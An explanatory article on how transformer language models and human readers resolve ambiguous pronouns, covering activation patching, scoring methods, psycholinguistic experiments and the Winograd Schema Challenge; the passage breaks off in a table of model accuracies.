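# How transformers resolve ambiguous pronouns, and whether they do it by understanding or by shortcuts

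## What an ambiguous pronoun is and how a transformer processes one

An ambiguous pronoun is one that could refer to more than one person or thing mentioned in a text. In the sentence "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't available", "he" could grammatically refer to either man. Readers take it to mean George, but if the last word is "successful" instead, they take it to mean Paul. Porada (2025) recounts in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* that researchers have tested language software on such problems since at least the 1960s.

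Today's language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually pick the right man as well. Nearly all of them are transformers, a type of neural network. A right answer doesn't show how the network reached it. It might pick George because it has built up some representation of a phone call with a man at each end, or because, in the text it learned from, sentences about calling someone often go on to mention that the other person was out. *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues, 2023) used the Paul and George pair as its main example when tracing how such choices are made inside a model.

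### Antecedents, cues and situations

A pronoun's *antecedent* is the earlier expression it refers back to. Paul and George are the two *candidate antecedents* of "he". *Coreference* is the relation between two expressions that refer to the same thing, which need not exist. Porada points out that a reader can follow a pronoun back to a fictional Robert as easily as to a real one, which is why linguists speak of entities in a discourse.

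A *surface cue* is a property of the wording, such as grammatical role, order or recency, that can guide the choice of referent without any knowledge of the situation. In 1978 the linguist Jerry Hobbs showed that crude rules, such as taking the candidate closest to the pronoun in the syntax, resolve many of the pronouns in ordinary text, though he noted that many others require knowledge of the world. It is often hard to tell which cue decided the choice, because several can favor the same candidate. In "The lawyer fascinated the judge. She was always so well prepared", an example from *A Bayesian Approach to German Personal and Demonstrative Pronouns*, most people take "she" to be the lawyer. The lawyer is the subject of the first sentence and the first person mentioned, and being well prepared could explain why she fascinated the judge.

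The cues to a pronoun's referent sometimes conflict. *A Probabilistic Reconciliation of Coherence-Driven and Centering-Driven Theories of Pronoun Interpretation* (Kehler and Rohde, 2013) shows this with sentences about an election. After "Mitt narrowly defeated Rick, and the press promptly followed him", most English speakers choose Mitt, the subject. If the first clause becomes "Rick was narrowly defeated by Mitt", they choose Rick, though the facts are the same, which suggests a preference for subjects. But in "Mitt narrowly defeated Rick, and Newt absolutely trounced him", they choose Rick, who is a grammatical object, as "him" is. They also choose Rick in "Mitt narrowly defeated Rick, and he quickly demanded a recount", because losers ask for recounts, even though the subject preference and the matching of grammatical roles both favour Mitt.

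These cues are the same in both sentences of the Paul and George pair. Paul is the subject and comes first, and George is nearer to the pronoun. A rule that uses only role, order or recency therefore chooses the same man both times and gets only one sentence right. Pairs with this design are called Winograd schemas and have become a standard test.

Rules about the words themselves can still work under that design. A *shortcut* is a rule that gives right answers on a test but would fail where the surface cue and the described situation point to different answers. For example, an older program from *A Knowledge Hunting Framework for Common Sense Reasoning* (2018) took the "successful" version and searched for text containing "tried to call" and "wasn't successful". It then checked whether the person who failed was the one calling or the one being called. One hit described a woman who "tried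 to call for him and then search for him herself", without success. The program gave this snippet its highest evidence score and counted it towards Paul, although the woman was probably shouting rather than telephoning. The procedure didn't check whether a telephone was involved, and it didn't need any idea of what a call is for.

A *situation model* is a representation of the entities, properties and events a text describes, including what it leaves unsaid. A reader of "the fish ate the worm", an example from Yamakoshi and colleagues, infers that the fish was probably hungry and that the worm is dead. In their analysis of the phone call, Paul's *trying* raises the possibility of success or failure, and George's being called raises the possibility that he is busy, but nothing raises the question of whether Paul was available. A *world model* is a more general, reusable representation of how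 things behave (for instance, that calls need somebody to pick up), from which a reader or a machine can build situation models of particular calls.

"Understanding" here means only that a model chooses the antecedent that fits the described situation, even when the wording points to another. Experiments can test this. Suppose George sits by the phone all day while Paul's boss keeps Paul in meetings. Paul wants to call George, but he isn't available until six. "He" is Paul, but the rule "the unavailable one is the one being called" wrongly picks George. A model that handled many such cases might still work quite differently from a person. According to Yamakoshi and colleagues, a model behaves *as if* it had a situation model when its answers flip sharply with the deciding word and the experimenter has controlled for confounds. They distinguish this from the stronger claim that it constructs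 the kind of situation model people do.

### Inside a transformer

A transformer cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of *layers*. Each layer computes an update for every position and adds it to the vector there, so each position carries a running total through the stack, which researchers call the *residual stream*. Within each layer, *attention heads* copy information from some positions to others, and the rest of the layer works on one position at a time. Since only the heads move information between positions, any influence of "available" on the pronoun, or on a name, has to pass through them.

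Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026), in *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, set out the arithmetic for recent models. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a *query* $q$, a *key* $k$ and a *value* $v$. The weight that position $j$ gives to position $i$ depends on how well the query at $j$ matches the key at $i$:

$$\alpha_{ji} = \frac{\exp\left(q_j \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q_j \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d}\right)}$$

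Here $d$ is the length of the query vector, and the sum in the denominator makes the weights add up to one. The head then averages the value vectors with those weights,

$$z_j = \sum_i \alpha_{ji} v_i$$

and a further matrix turns $z_j$ into the head's contribution to the residual stream at $j$.

Suppose that a blank stands in place of "he", and that one head's matching scores (the quantities inside the exponentials) are 3 for "George", 1 for "Paul" and very negative for everything else. Then $e^3 \approx 20.1$ and $e^1 \approx 2.7$, so the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the head writes mostly George's value vector into the blank. Queries and keys determine only these weights, while the value vectors determine what information the head copies. A large weight on "George" is therefore not enough to show that the head has copied George's identity. The value vector might hold that identity,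 or it might hold only the fact that the word is a singular male name, which is equally true of "Paul".

Models also differ in which positions a head can draw on. *Next-word models*, the kind behind chatbots, predict each token from the tokens before it, so their heads can't draw on later positions. *Masked-word models*, such as BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, learn to fill in tokens hidden during training, and their heads can draw on positions in both directions. When a next-word model processes "he" in the Paul and George sentence, it has not yet received "successful" or "available", so its activations at "he" are identical in the two versions. It can only choose between Paul and George at the last word or later. A masked-word model can make that choice at the position of "he".

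These activations are all numbers in a program, so researchers can overwrite them. In *patching*, also called *activation patching* or *interchange intervention*, they run the model on the "available" sentence and save its activations. They then run it on the "successful" sentence and, partway through, replace one activation (such as one head's output at one position) with the saved one. If the preference swings from Paul towards George, that activation carried some of what distinguishes the two sentences. Researchers measure the swing by comparing the odds of one name over the other before and after the replacement. If the preference doesn't change, the activation made no difference on its own, though a second component may have been serving the same function. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components that interventions like this show to carry out a particular behaviour.

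### Four ways to read off a model's choice

A language model outputs probabilities for words, and these don't directly identify a pronoun's antecedent. Researchers have to infer which antecedent the model chose, and their method affects what they find.

With a masked-word model, researchers can blank out the pronoun and compare the probabilities of "Paul" and "George" in the gap, as Yamakoshi and colleagues do. For candidates of several tokens, they use the method from *A Hybrid Neural Network Model for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019), which uses one blank per token and averages the log probabilities so that long names are not penalized for their length. The method is simple, but it scores a slightly odd sentence, since people seldom write "Paul tried to call George but George wasn't available".

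Next-word models need a different approach because the deciding words come after the gap. Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, replace the pronoun with each name in turn and score the result with the model. The *full* score is the probability of the whole sentence, and the *partial* score is the probability of the words after the name, given everything up to and including the name. The table shows a worked example for the "available" sentence, using invented natural-log probabilities. It omits the opening words, which are the same for either name and therefore cancel.

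| Name in place of "he" | The name | "wasn't" | "available" | Partial score | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul | −2.0 | −2.5 | −5.0 | −7.5 | −9.5 |
| George | −4.0 | −2.4 | −3.7 | −6.1 | −10.1 |

On partial scoring George leads by $-6.1 - (-7.5) = 1.4$. The logistic function turns a difference $D$ in log probability into a probability:

$$\sigma(D) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-D}}, \qquad \sigma(1.4) \approx 0.80$$

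So the model gives George a probability of 0.80. On full scoring, the difference is $-10.1 - (-9.5) = -0.6$, so George's probability falls to about 0.35 and the answer is Paul. The two scores differ because this imaginary model gives "Paul" a much higher probability than "George" after "but", before it has processed anything about availability. Trinh and Le's models made this error on the Paul and George sentence, choosing wrongly under full scoring and correctly under partial scoring.

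If "successful" replaces "available" and scores −3.6 after "Paul" and −4.9 after "George", the partial scores become −6.1 for Paul and −7.3 for George. George's probability drops to $\sigma(-1.2) \approx 0.23$, so the choice correctly switches to Paul.

The 0.80 compares two strings on the assumption that both names were equally likely to begin with, and it may not match the confidence the model would report if asked. That assumption is also why partial scoring tends to work. One explanation, in *A Brief Survey and Comparative Study of Recent Development of Pronoun Coreference* (2020), is that partial scoring reduces the advantage a candidate gets from being a more common word. Partial scoring does not always do better. With a single word-level model, Trinh and Le got 56.4% from partial scoring and 53.8% from full scoring on 273 Winograd questions. On another set of 60 questions, they got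 53.3% and 60.0%, a reversal they attributed to the small size of that set. Their models were mostly recurrent networks, the design that transformers replaced. Comparing the two substitutions word by word also shows which words favor a candidate. In the table, the word "available" accounts for 1.3 of George's 1.4 lead. When Trinh and Le made this kind of comparison, the special word was among the top two in 97 of 133 cases.

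A third measure is the probability of the next pronoun. Upadhye, Bergen and Kehler (2020), in *Predicting Reference*, gave next-word models openings such as "John impresses Mary because" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Other words take most of the probability, so the two values are rescaled to add up to one. If "he" gets 0.12 and "she" gets 0.08, John gets 0.6. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, likewise compare only the pronouns, since a word like "the" can be more probable than any of them. Masked-word models need text after the gap, so *John praised Mary because he?* (2021) adds "was a dax", where "dax" is a made-up noun that gives no clue about which person is meant. The measure works only if the two people take different pronouns. It can't distinguish Paul from George, because the probability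 of "he" covers both men.

Finally, researchers can ask the model directly what a pronoun refers to. Porada shows several formats for a sentence about a bee that landed on a flower "because it had pollen". The prompt can ask what "it" refers to, offer lettered options, leave the model to complete "it refers to", or have the model label every mention in the passage. Lam, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility*, add yes/no questions about whether the pronoun refers to the subject, and record either the answer or the probability of "Yes". Yamakoshi and colleagues could collect only answers from GPT-4, because the service did not expose its raw probabilities. When a model is asked directly, the result depends on how well it handles the question as well as the pronoun. Lam and colleagues found that models without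 instruction training could not follow the prompts reliably, and that the others changed their pattern of answers from one prompt to the next.

### Predicting a pronoun and interpreting one

Of the four measures, only the question keeps the ambiguous pronoun in the text. Filling the gap and substituting names both remove it, and next-pronoun prediction stops just before it. Its absence may matter because human readers get information from the pronoun itself.

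Kehler and Rohde (2019), in *Prominence and coherence in a Bayesian theory of pronoun interpretation*, express this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{referent} \mid \text{pronoun}) = \frac{P(\text{pronoun} \mid \text{referent})\, P(\text{referent})}{\sum_{r} P(\text{pronoun} \mid r)\, P(r)}$$

The term on the left represents interpretation, the probability that a pronoun refers to this person given that it has appeared. $P(\text{referent})$ is the probability that the text will mention this person next, using any expression. $P(\text{pronoun} \mid \text{referent})$ is the probability that a writer who means this person will use a pronoun instead of, for example, a name. The denominator adds up the product of these two probabilities for every candidate $r$.

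After "Amanda detested Brittany", people expect to hear what was detestable about Brittany, so suppose the next sentence has a 0.2 chance of starting with a mention of Amanda and a 0.8 chance of starting with a mention of Brittany. Writers tend to use pronouns for subjects and names for everyone else, so suppose the chance that the mention is a pronoun is 0.8 for Amanda and 0.3 for Brittany. The products are 0.16 and 0.24, and Amanda's share is $0.16 / 0.40 = 0.4$. Starting the next sentence with "She" has doubled Amanda's chances, though Brittany is still more likely. These numbers are invented, but in experiments that Kehler and Rohde review, adding a pronoun to the prompt moved people's continuations towards the subject in all eight types of context. *Pronoun interpretation in Mandarin Chinese follows principles of Bayesian inference* also reports three experiments in which interpretation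 did not simply mirror either the expectations or the habits of pronoun use.

Upadhye and colleagues intend their he-or-she measure to estimate only the expectation term. It is a slightly imperfect estimate even of that, since a model that predicted that Mary would be mentioned next but tended to repeat her name would give "she" a low probability. Bayes' rule relates expectation to interpretation for an ideal reader, but whether a neural network follows the rule has to be tested. Next-word probabilities cannot test this when both people take the same pronoun. Lam and colleagues point out that after "John infuriated Bill", the probability of "he" is a single number that doesn't show whether the model links the pronoun to John or Bill, so they use questions instead.

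The task in Trinley and colleagues appears to be next-pronoun prediction, which is different again. A text introduces a technician as "they", and the model has to fill the gap in "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair". The model has to supply a pronoun for a known person, whereas in the Paul and George example it has to work out which person a given pronoun refers to. Porada borrows a principle from the social sciences that when two measures of supposedly the same ability disagree, they may be measuring different things. A model can reuse the technician's pronoun and still pick the wrong man in the phone call, or the reverse, without being inconsistent, so scores for predicting pronouns and scores for interpreting them should not be averaged together.

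## Experiments on how people resolve pronouns

Psychologists have tested how people resolve ambiguous pronouns since the 1970s, mostly with short invented passages about two people. In some experiments, readers say whom the pronoun refers to or finish a sentence that stops at "he". These methods show a final choice but require readers to make one. Other experiments record reading times or eye movements. These measures can detect difficulty or attention mid-sentence, but slow reading alone doesn't show which person the reader had in mind.

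### Subjects, parallel roles and first mention

Rosalind Crawley, Rosemary Stevenson and David Kleinman (1990) tested whether people take an ambiguous pronoun to refer to the subject of the earlier clause or to the person in the same grammatical role as the pronoun. They used object pronouns because the two preferences give the same answer for subject pronouns. One of their items ends "Brenda copied Harriet and Bill watched her", where "her" is Brenda under the subject preference and Harriet under role matching. Seminck and Amsili (2017) reused the 40 ambiguous items in *A Computational Model of Human Preferences for Pronoun Resolution* and report that people chose the subject 60% of the time.

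Later researchers objected that role matching could not apply to many of these items. In "Cheryl spoke to Monica about the next meeting and Steven questioned her about it", Monica follows a preposition and "her" is a direct object, so neither woman has the pronoun's role. Smyth (1994) used more closely matched clauses, such as "John pushed Sammy and then Evelyn kicked him", and people chose the object 88% of the time. With subject pronouns, as in "Mary helped Julie change the tire and then she helped Peter change the oil", they always chose the subject. Smyth had only ten items of each kind, but 88% is well above the 40% in the earlier experiment. *Strategies in Pronoun Comprehension* compared the subject preference with matching by role and by order of mention, and still found a bias towards subjects.

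Chambers and Smyth (1998) found reading-time evidence for role matching. According to *Discourse coherence and pronoun resolution* (Wolf, Gibson and Desmet, 2004), people read sentences like "Fiona complimented Craig, and James congratulated him" faster than the same sentences with "her". Gender determines the referent in both versions, so the result shows that an object pronoun is easier to process when it refers to the object of the previous clause, but not whom readers would choose if the pronoun were ambiguous.

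In English the subject usually comes first, so an apparent preference for the subject could also be a preference for whoever the text mentions first. Morton Gernsbacher and David Hargreaves argued for first mention in 1988. Finnish word order is more flexible and allows the object to come first, so Järvikivi and colleagues (2005) used it to vary grammatical role and order of mention independently. Both affected which person listeners looked at after a pronoun. Recency matters too, at least in narrowing the search. *In search of referents for nouns and pronouns* (Clark and Sengul, 1979) explains that understanding "she" often means searching memory for a female mentioned in the last sentence or two, though sometimes it takes a more complicated inference.

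### Verbs that imply a cause

Some preferences come from the verb. In 1974 Catherine Garvey and Alfonso Caramazza proposed that many verbs make either their subject or their object seem the likely cause of the event, a property called *implicit causality*. Garvey, Caramazza and Yates tested this in *Factors influencing assignment of pronoun antecedents* by having 28 students complete recorded fragments such as "The father scolded his son because he...". For "scold", 23 completions were about the person being scolded and 3 about the scolder. For "confess to", 23 were about the person confessing and 2 about the listener. All 13 usable completions for "call" were about the caller. Other verbs showed little bias; completions for "tie up" split 10 to 8.

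None of the students reported noticing that the pronouns were ambiguous. This is consistent with a strong expectation determining early on who each pronoun referred to, but doesn't prove it, since anyone who writes "because he was rude" must already have someone in mind.

Later researchers put the bias on a numerical scale. Ferstl and colleagues (2011) collected completions for 305 English verbs from 96 people, and *John praised Mary because he?* gives their formula:

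$$\text{bias} = 100 \times \frac{s - o}{s + o}$$

Here $s$ counts the completions about the subject and $o$ those about the object, so the score runs from −100 to 100. On this scale, the students' answers would score −77 for "scold" and 11 for "tie up". A weakness of completion experiments is that the reasons people invent differ in more than whom they concern. Hartshorne and Snedeker (2013) avoided this by supplying a reason with no content, "because he was a dax", and asking who the dax was.

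*Comprehension of Anaphoric Pronouns* (Caramazza, Grober and colleagues, 1977) tested what happens when the stated reason goes against the verb's bias. It used pairs such as "Tom scolded Bill because he was annoying", which fits the bias of "scold", and "Tom scolded Bill because he was annoyed", which goes against it. Beforehand, 52 judges checked that both versions were clear, and at least 91% agreed on the antecedent of every ambiguous sentence. In the experiment, 48 people saw each sentence on a screen and said the antecedent's name aloud as soon as they knew it. In control sentences, the two names differed in gender, so the pronoun could refer to only one person. The table gives the average response times for 14 verbs.

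| | Reason fits the verb's bias | Reason goes against it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both people match the pronoun | 3.586 s | 3.722 s | 0.136 s |
| Only one person matches | 2.908 s | 3.228 s | 0.320 s |

Gender made people faster but didn't remove the delay. The delay was larger in the control sentences, though the difference was not statistically reliable. These results suggest that the verb's bias helps people choose between otherwise equal candidates and also affects how easily they connect a reason with an event, even when the grammar allows only one antecedent.

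"Follow" and "approach" showed the opposite pattern to the average, probably because of the reasons that came with them. People found "because he looked suspicious" a better reason for following someone than "because he felt suspicious", although the verb's bias favored the follower. Caramazza and colleagues measured the total time from the appearance of the sentence to the spoken name, which can't show whether the extra time came from revising an early guess at "he" or from fitting the parts of the sentence together at the end. They favored the early guess.

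It is also unclear whether the bias is part of the meaning of "scold" or comes from knowing what usually leads to a scolding. Garvey and colleagues explicitly left this open. Either way, the bias concerns the reason for the event, and a different connective can reverse it. People tend to write about Gary after "Gary scared Anna because", but about Anna after "Gary scared Anna so".

### How one sentence follows from another

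The effect of "because" and "so" suggests that readers resolve pronouns using their idea of how two clauses are connected. Linguists call this connection a *coherence relation*. In an *Explanation* the second clause gives the cause of the first, in a *Result* it gives the effect, and in a *Parallel* relation the clauses describe similar events. In 1979 Jerry Hobbs proposed that people resolve pronouns in the course of working out how sentences fit together, rather than by a separate procedure. On his account, they settle on the referent that makes the sentences fit.

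In *Grammatical and Coherence-Based Factors in Pronoun Interpretation*, Kertz, Kehler and Elman (2006) used this idea to explain the conflict between preferences for subjects and for parallel roles. They gave 32 students sentences starting "Samuel threatened Justin with a knife, and" and asked who did what. When the continuation described a similar event ("he blindfolded Erin"), people took "he" to be Samuel, the subject, 98% of the time. When it described a result ("he alerted security"), they chose the subject only 5% of the time. Object pronouns showed the reverse pattern, with people choosing the subject 10% of the time for similar events ("Erin blindfolded him") and 94% for results ("Erin stopped him"). Overall, people chose the subject 52% of the time and the object 48%, so an experimenter could produce either preference by changing the mix of sentences. Adding or removing a phrase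 to make the clauses match more exactly made no reliable difference, which counts against Smyth's requirement of closely matched structure.

Wolf and colleagues found the same reversal in reading times. Forty people pressed a key to reveal each word of sentences such as "Fiona complimented Craig and similarly James congratulated him". They read the pronoun and the next word faster when the pronoun referred to Craig, the object. After "Fiona defeated Craig and so", they were faster with "her", which referred to Fiona, the subject.

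Both experiments changed the verbs along with the coherence relation. Readers could have used their knowledge that a person threatened with a knife has a reason to call security, or that people congratulate winners, without considering how the clauses were related. The results rule out a single fixed rule about grammatical roles, but they don't separate the effect of the coherence relation from the effect of how plausible the events were.

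Stevenson, Crawley and Kleinman (1994) asked people to continue the passage "John passed the comic to Bill. He ...". Participants took "he" to be John 51% of the time and Bill 49%, so they seemed to have no preference. Kehler and Rohde ran their own version, got 57% for John, and sorted the continuations by their relation to the first sentence. "He started reading it" is an *Occasion*, which continues from the end of the first event, when Bill has the comic. "He did it behind the teacher's back" is an *Elaboration*, which describes the same event in more detail. "He had finished with it" is an *Explanation*.

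| Relation to the first sentence | Share of continuations | "He" is John | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasion | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Elaboration | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| Explanation | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Violated expectation | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| Result | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The products add up to about 0.55, close to the overall figure of 0.57. The apparent indifference comes from averaging strong, opposing preferences. Changing the verb to "was passing", which leaves the transfer unfinished, raised the share for John to 80%. John is the giver and the subject in both versions, so neither role can explain the change, but an unfinished transfer gives readers less reason to focus on Bill.

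If this account is right, changing people's expectations about the relation should change how they interpret the pronoun, even if the text stays the same. Rohde, Kehler and Elman tested this in *Pronoun Interpretation as a Side Effect of Discourse Coherence*. They asked some participants to continue the passages by answering "What happened next?" and others by answering "Why?". The first group wrote mostly Occasions and chose the giver 34% of the time. The second wrote mostly Explanations and chose the giver 82% of the time. Within each relation, the preference hardly changed from the earlier experiment. For Explanations, it went from 80% to 82%.

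This result would be hard to explain with a rule about subjects or parallel roles, since every participant saw the same sentences. But the participants were continuing a story, so they could decide what happened next as well as who "he" was, whereas a reader has to fit the pronoun to events that somebody else chose.

### What the pronoun itself adds

A writer's choice of a pronoun over a name is evidence about who is meant, but Hobbs's account relies only on the rest of the passage. In the comic experiments, 84% of continuations mentioned the recipient first when the prompt stopped before "He", compared with 48% when the prompt included it. Bayes' rule accounts for this difference by multiplying each person's chance of being mentioned next by the chance that a writer would use a pronoun for that person. The second factor can reverse which person is more likely.

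Suppose the next sentence has a 0.4 chance of mentioning the previous subject first and a 0.6 chance of mentioning the object. Suppose also that writers use a pronoun for 0.8 of their mentions of subjects and 0.4 of their mentions of objects. Then

$$P(\text{subject} \mid \text{pronoun}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.32}{0.56} \approx 0.57$$

The pronoun more likely refers to the subject, although the object was the likelier person to come up next.

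People show this reversal too. After "Brittany was amazed by Amanda," people who could continue however they liked mentioned Amanda first 76% of the time, presumably to say what was amazing about her. But they used a pronoun for 87% of their mentions of Brittany, the subject, and for only 23% of their mentions of Amanda. These averages imply a probability of about 54% that "She" is Brittany, and Kehler and Rohde calculated 59% from their data. When the prompt included "She", people chose Brittany 60% of the time. For the active version, "Amanda amazed Brittany. She", they calculated 81% for Amanda, and people chose her 74% of the time. The predictions and the choices came from separate sets of continuations, so the comparison does test the rule, though the test is small.

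The account also makes the surprising claim that writers are no more likely to use a pronoun for the person readers expect to come next. Fukumura and van Gompel (2010) tested this with verbs like "scare" and "fear", which point to different people as the cause. The type of verb changed whom participants wrote about, but barely changed how often they used pronouns: 76% and 74% of the time for subjects, and 61% and 60% for objects. Jennifer Arnold (2001) did find that writers used pronouns somewhat more often for recipients than for givers. However, her two sets of sentences also used different verbs, and the effect was small compared with that of grammatical role.

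### Knowledge of the situation

Expectations about causes and consequences probably draw on knowledge of the world, but few of these experiments test how quickly people use that knowledge. Lorraine Tyler and William Marslen-Wilson (1982) tried to test this with spoken passages. In one, Philip sees an old woman fall in the street, and she seems unable to get up. Participants then heard "Philip ran towards", "He ran towards" or "Running towards", and immediately had to read aloud the word "him" or "her". "Her" fits, because Philip is the one running. The first fragment names him, and the second identifies him by gender. The third gives no grammatical clue, so listeners have to work out who is running from the fact that the woman seems unable to get up. People were slower to say "him" than "her" by a similar amount after all three fragments.

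Listeners had evidently worked out who was running by the time the word appeared. The third fragment contains no pronoun, so the experiment tests how people identify an unstated subject, but the inference is the kind Hobbs had in mind. Peter Gordon and Kimberly Scearce (1995) found a similar influence on pronouns. In a story about Bill wanting John to look over some papers, readers took "he" to mean Bill in "he never sent them" and John in "he never received them".

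These experiments show that people are sensitive to what is plausible in the situation, but that sensitivity could come from understanding the situation or from having learned which words tend to follow others. In ordinary text, people who have just fallen rarely run in the next sentence, and a listener could have learned that pattern. Later researchers have used language models as a statistical control to estimate how much such patterns can explain.

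### When readers don't settle on anyone

Steven Greene, Gail McKoon and Roger Ratcliff (1992) questioned an assumption behind the experiments described so far, that readers decide whom a pronoun refers to. They interrupted readers with one of the names from the passage and timed how quickly the readers recognized it. If readers had linked the pronoun to one of two people, they should have recognized that person's name faster than the other's. Often they didn't, even when the pronoun's gender fitted only one of the two. The researchers concluded that readers do not always identify a unique referent, and that whether they do depends on how prominent the person is and on the reader's goals.

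The timing of the test also matters. Stevenson discusses an experiment in which both candidates seemed to be active in memory at the end of a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun. Readers may not have chosen between them, or the result may reflect how readers pull any sentence together at its end. To tell these explanations apart, experimenters have to test readers before the sentence ends, for instance by presenting it one phrase at a time, as Stevenson did.

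Fernanda Ferreira and Nikole Patson (2007) describe a broader view, *good-enough processing*, in which people often interpret a sentence only in as much detail as their purpose requires. Some of the evidence comes from sentences without ambiguous pronouns, such as "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib". Many readers say that Anna dressed the baby, although the grammar requires that she dressed herself. They form a plausible first impression and don't fully correct it. A reader of a story might treat "he" the same way, and remember that one of the men was annoyed without registering which.

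This possibility limits what the other experiments can show. Caramazza's participants had to name somebody, and the people continuing stories had to write about somebody. Even the reading-time experiment by Wolf and colleagues gave readers a reason to keep track, because it followed each sentence with a question such as "Did James congratulate Fiona?" and flashed "INCORRECT" after a wrong answer. Readers still got 14% to 21% of the questions wrong, depending on the sentence type, even though gender made every pronoun unambiguous. Some of those errors were surely lapses of memory or attention, but the error rate still makes it hard to claim that people automatically resolve every pronoun they read.

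### English and French readers

Pronoun preferences can differ between languages, which suggests that they don't come only from general habits of thought. In *Language specific preferences in anaphor resolution*, Hemforth, Konieczny and colleagues (2010) compared "The postman met the street-sweeper before he went home" with its French and German translations. In a questionnaire with 32 native speakers of each language, English and German readers more often took the pronoun to mean the postman, the subject of the sentence, while French readers more often chose the street-sweeper.

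Eye movements showed the same contrast. Participants looked at a picture of both characters while listening to sentences that only later made clear who "he" was. During the ambiguous part, about 56% of English listeners' looks at the two characters went to the subject, compared with about 43% for French listeners. Looks don't always reflect interpretation, and the French listeners might just have kept looking at the last person mentioned. But French listeners shown the same pictures looked more at the subject when the second clause became a new sentence beginning "Puis il" ("Then he").

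A likely reason is that French speakers who mean the postman can use an infinitive, "avant de rentrer" ("before going home"), which can only refer to the subject. A listener who hears "avant qu'il rentre" instead might infer that the speaker means the street-sweeper, since the speaker would have used the infinitive to mean the postman. But English speakers can also say "before going home", so by the same reasoning English listeners should choose the street-sweeper too.

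English and French speakers differ in how often they use the alternative. In small samples of 100 sentences per language, the pronoun after "before" referred to the subject in 64% of English sentences and 77% of German ones. In French it referred to the object in every sentence from the newspaper *Le Monde* and in 85% of those from internet newsgroups. Hemforth and colleagues suggest that French speakers favor the infinitive because "avant que" requires a subjunctive verb, which takes more effort, and that listeners then learn the resulting pattern from experience. In the slightly different version Schulz gives in *(Where) do LLMs learn cross-linguistic pronoun biases?*, listeners reason about what the speaker could have said, and frequency indicates how available the alternative is. The samples are too small to decide between these versions. In both, part of what French readers know about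 "il" is a fact about French usage, which a person or a model could learn from enough French text.

### Which cues the wording supplies

The human experiments make it possible to say roughly how far each cue depends on more than the words.

| Cue | Effect on people | Available from the wording alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and number | Rule out candidates that don't match | Usually, but "the secretary" could be a man or a woman |
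| Subject role | Favors the previous subject | Yes |
| Parallel role | Favors the person in the same role as the pronoun | The role is, but whether two events are similar depends on their meaning |
| First mention | Favors the person mentioned first | Yes |
| Recency | Narrows the search to the last sentence or two | Yes |
| Implicit causality | Favors the person the verb makes seem responsible | Largely, since the bias goes with the verb, though it may reflect knowledge of typical causes |
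| Coherence relation | Can reverse the preferences for subjects and parallel roles | Partly: "because" marks an Explanation, but after a full stop readers must infer the relation |
| Alternative constructions | Move French readers towards the object after "avant que" | Yes, for someone who knows how often people use each construction |
| Plausibility in the situation | Favors the person who could or would do what the text describes | No, although word patterns often point to the same person |

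## Winograd schemas and other tests of accuracy

Plausibility is the only cue guiding human readers that the wording doesn't supply. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing language software on sentences where, he hoped, no other cue would help. The design comes from an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. In "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", they take it to mean the demonstrators.

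### The design of the challenge

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed pairs like this one, or the one about Paul and George, as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The two sentences in a pair differ in only one or two words. A program receives one of them at random and chooses between two candidates, so a rule that ignores the deciding word is right only half the time on average.

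Other conditions are meant to exclude shortcuts that use the deciding word. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, give examples of pairs that break these conditions. In one, women stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic, which is too easy because pills can't be pregnant. In another, a racecar zooms by a school bus because "it" was going so fast or so slow. That pair fails because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text. Both sentences in a pair should also sound so natural that a reader might not notice the ambiguity.

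The best-known schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large", with "small" as the alternative. A reader presumably resolves "it" by knowing that an object won't fit if it is too big or its container is too small. In another schema, a man paid for his friend's college education, but the friend acts as though it never happened. Deciding which of them is "hurt" and which is "ungrateful" depends on knowing that college is expensive, so the schema might not work in a country where it is nearly free. The designers assumed that a program would need the same knowledge. They also expected that a program with all the knowledge required by their collection of schemas would know a good deal more.

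Schemas were hard to write. Davis wrote most of the collection in the summer of 2010, at a steady three an hour, and abandoned many attempts. In one, Tom's books were full of mistakes, and some of "them" were quite foolish in one version and quite worthless in the other. It failed because people speak of foolish mistakes far more often than foolish books. The standard collection has 285 sentences, and many researchers report results on the first 273, known as WSC273.

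Human readers don't always choose the most plausible referent. If the first clause becomes "The demonstrators were denied a permit by the city council", people generally take "they" in "they feared violence" to mean the demonstrators, who are now the subject. So a schema measures knowledge only if its wording lets readers use that knowledge to choose the referent. A reader who gets a badly worded schema wrong may still know what city councils worry about.

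### How models reached human scores

The challenge ran as a competition only once, in 2016. The organizers used 60 ambiguous pronouns from published text as a qualifying round, and the best of the six programs got 58% right. Many early programs combined explicit facts with logical rules, and they usually had most trouble converting the facts and the sentence into a usable form. One such program from 2019 solved 84.2% of the 285 sentences when a person did this conversion by hand, but fewer than half when software parsed the sentences.

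Language models avoided this step because they work directly on text. Kocijan and colleagues collected their scores on WSC273:

| Year | System | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Trinh and Le's 14 models combined | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT with extra training on pronouns | 72.5% |
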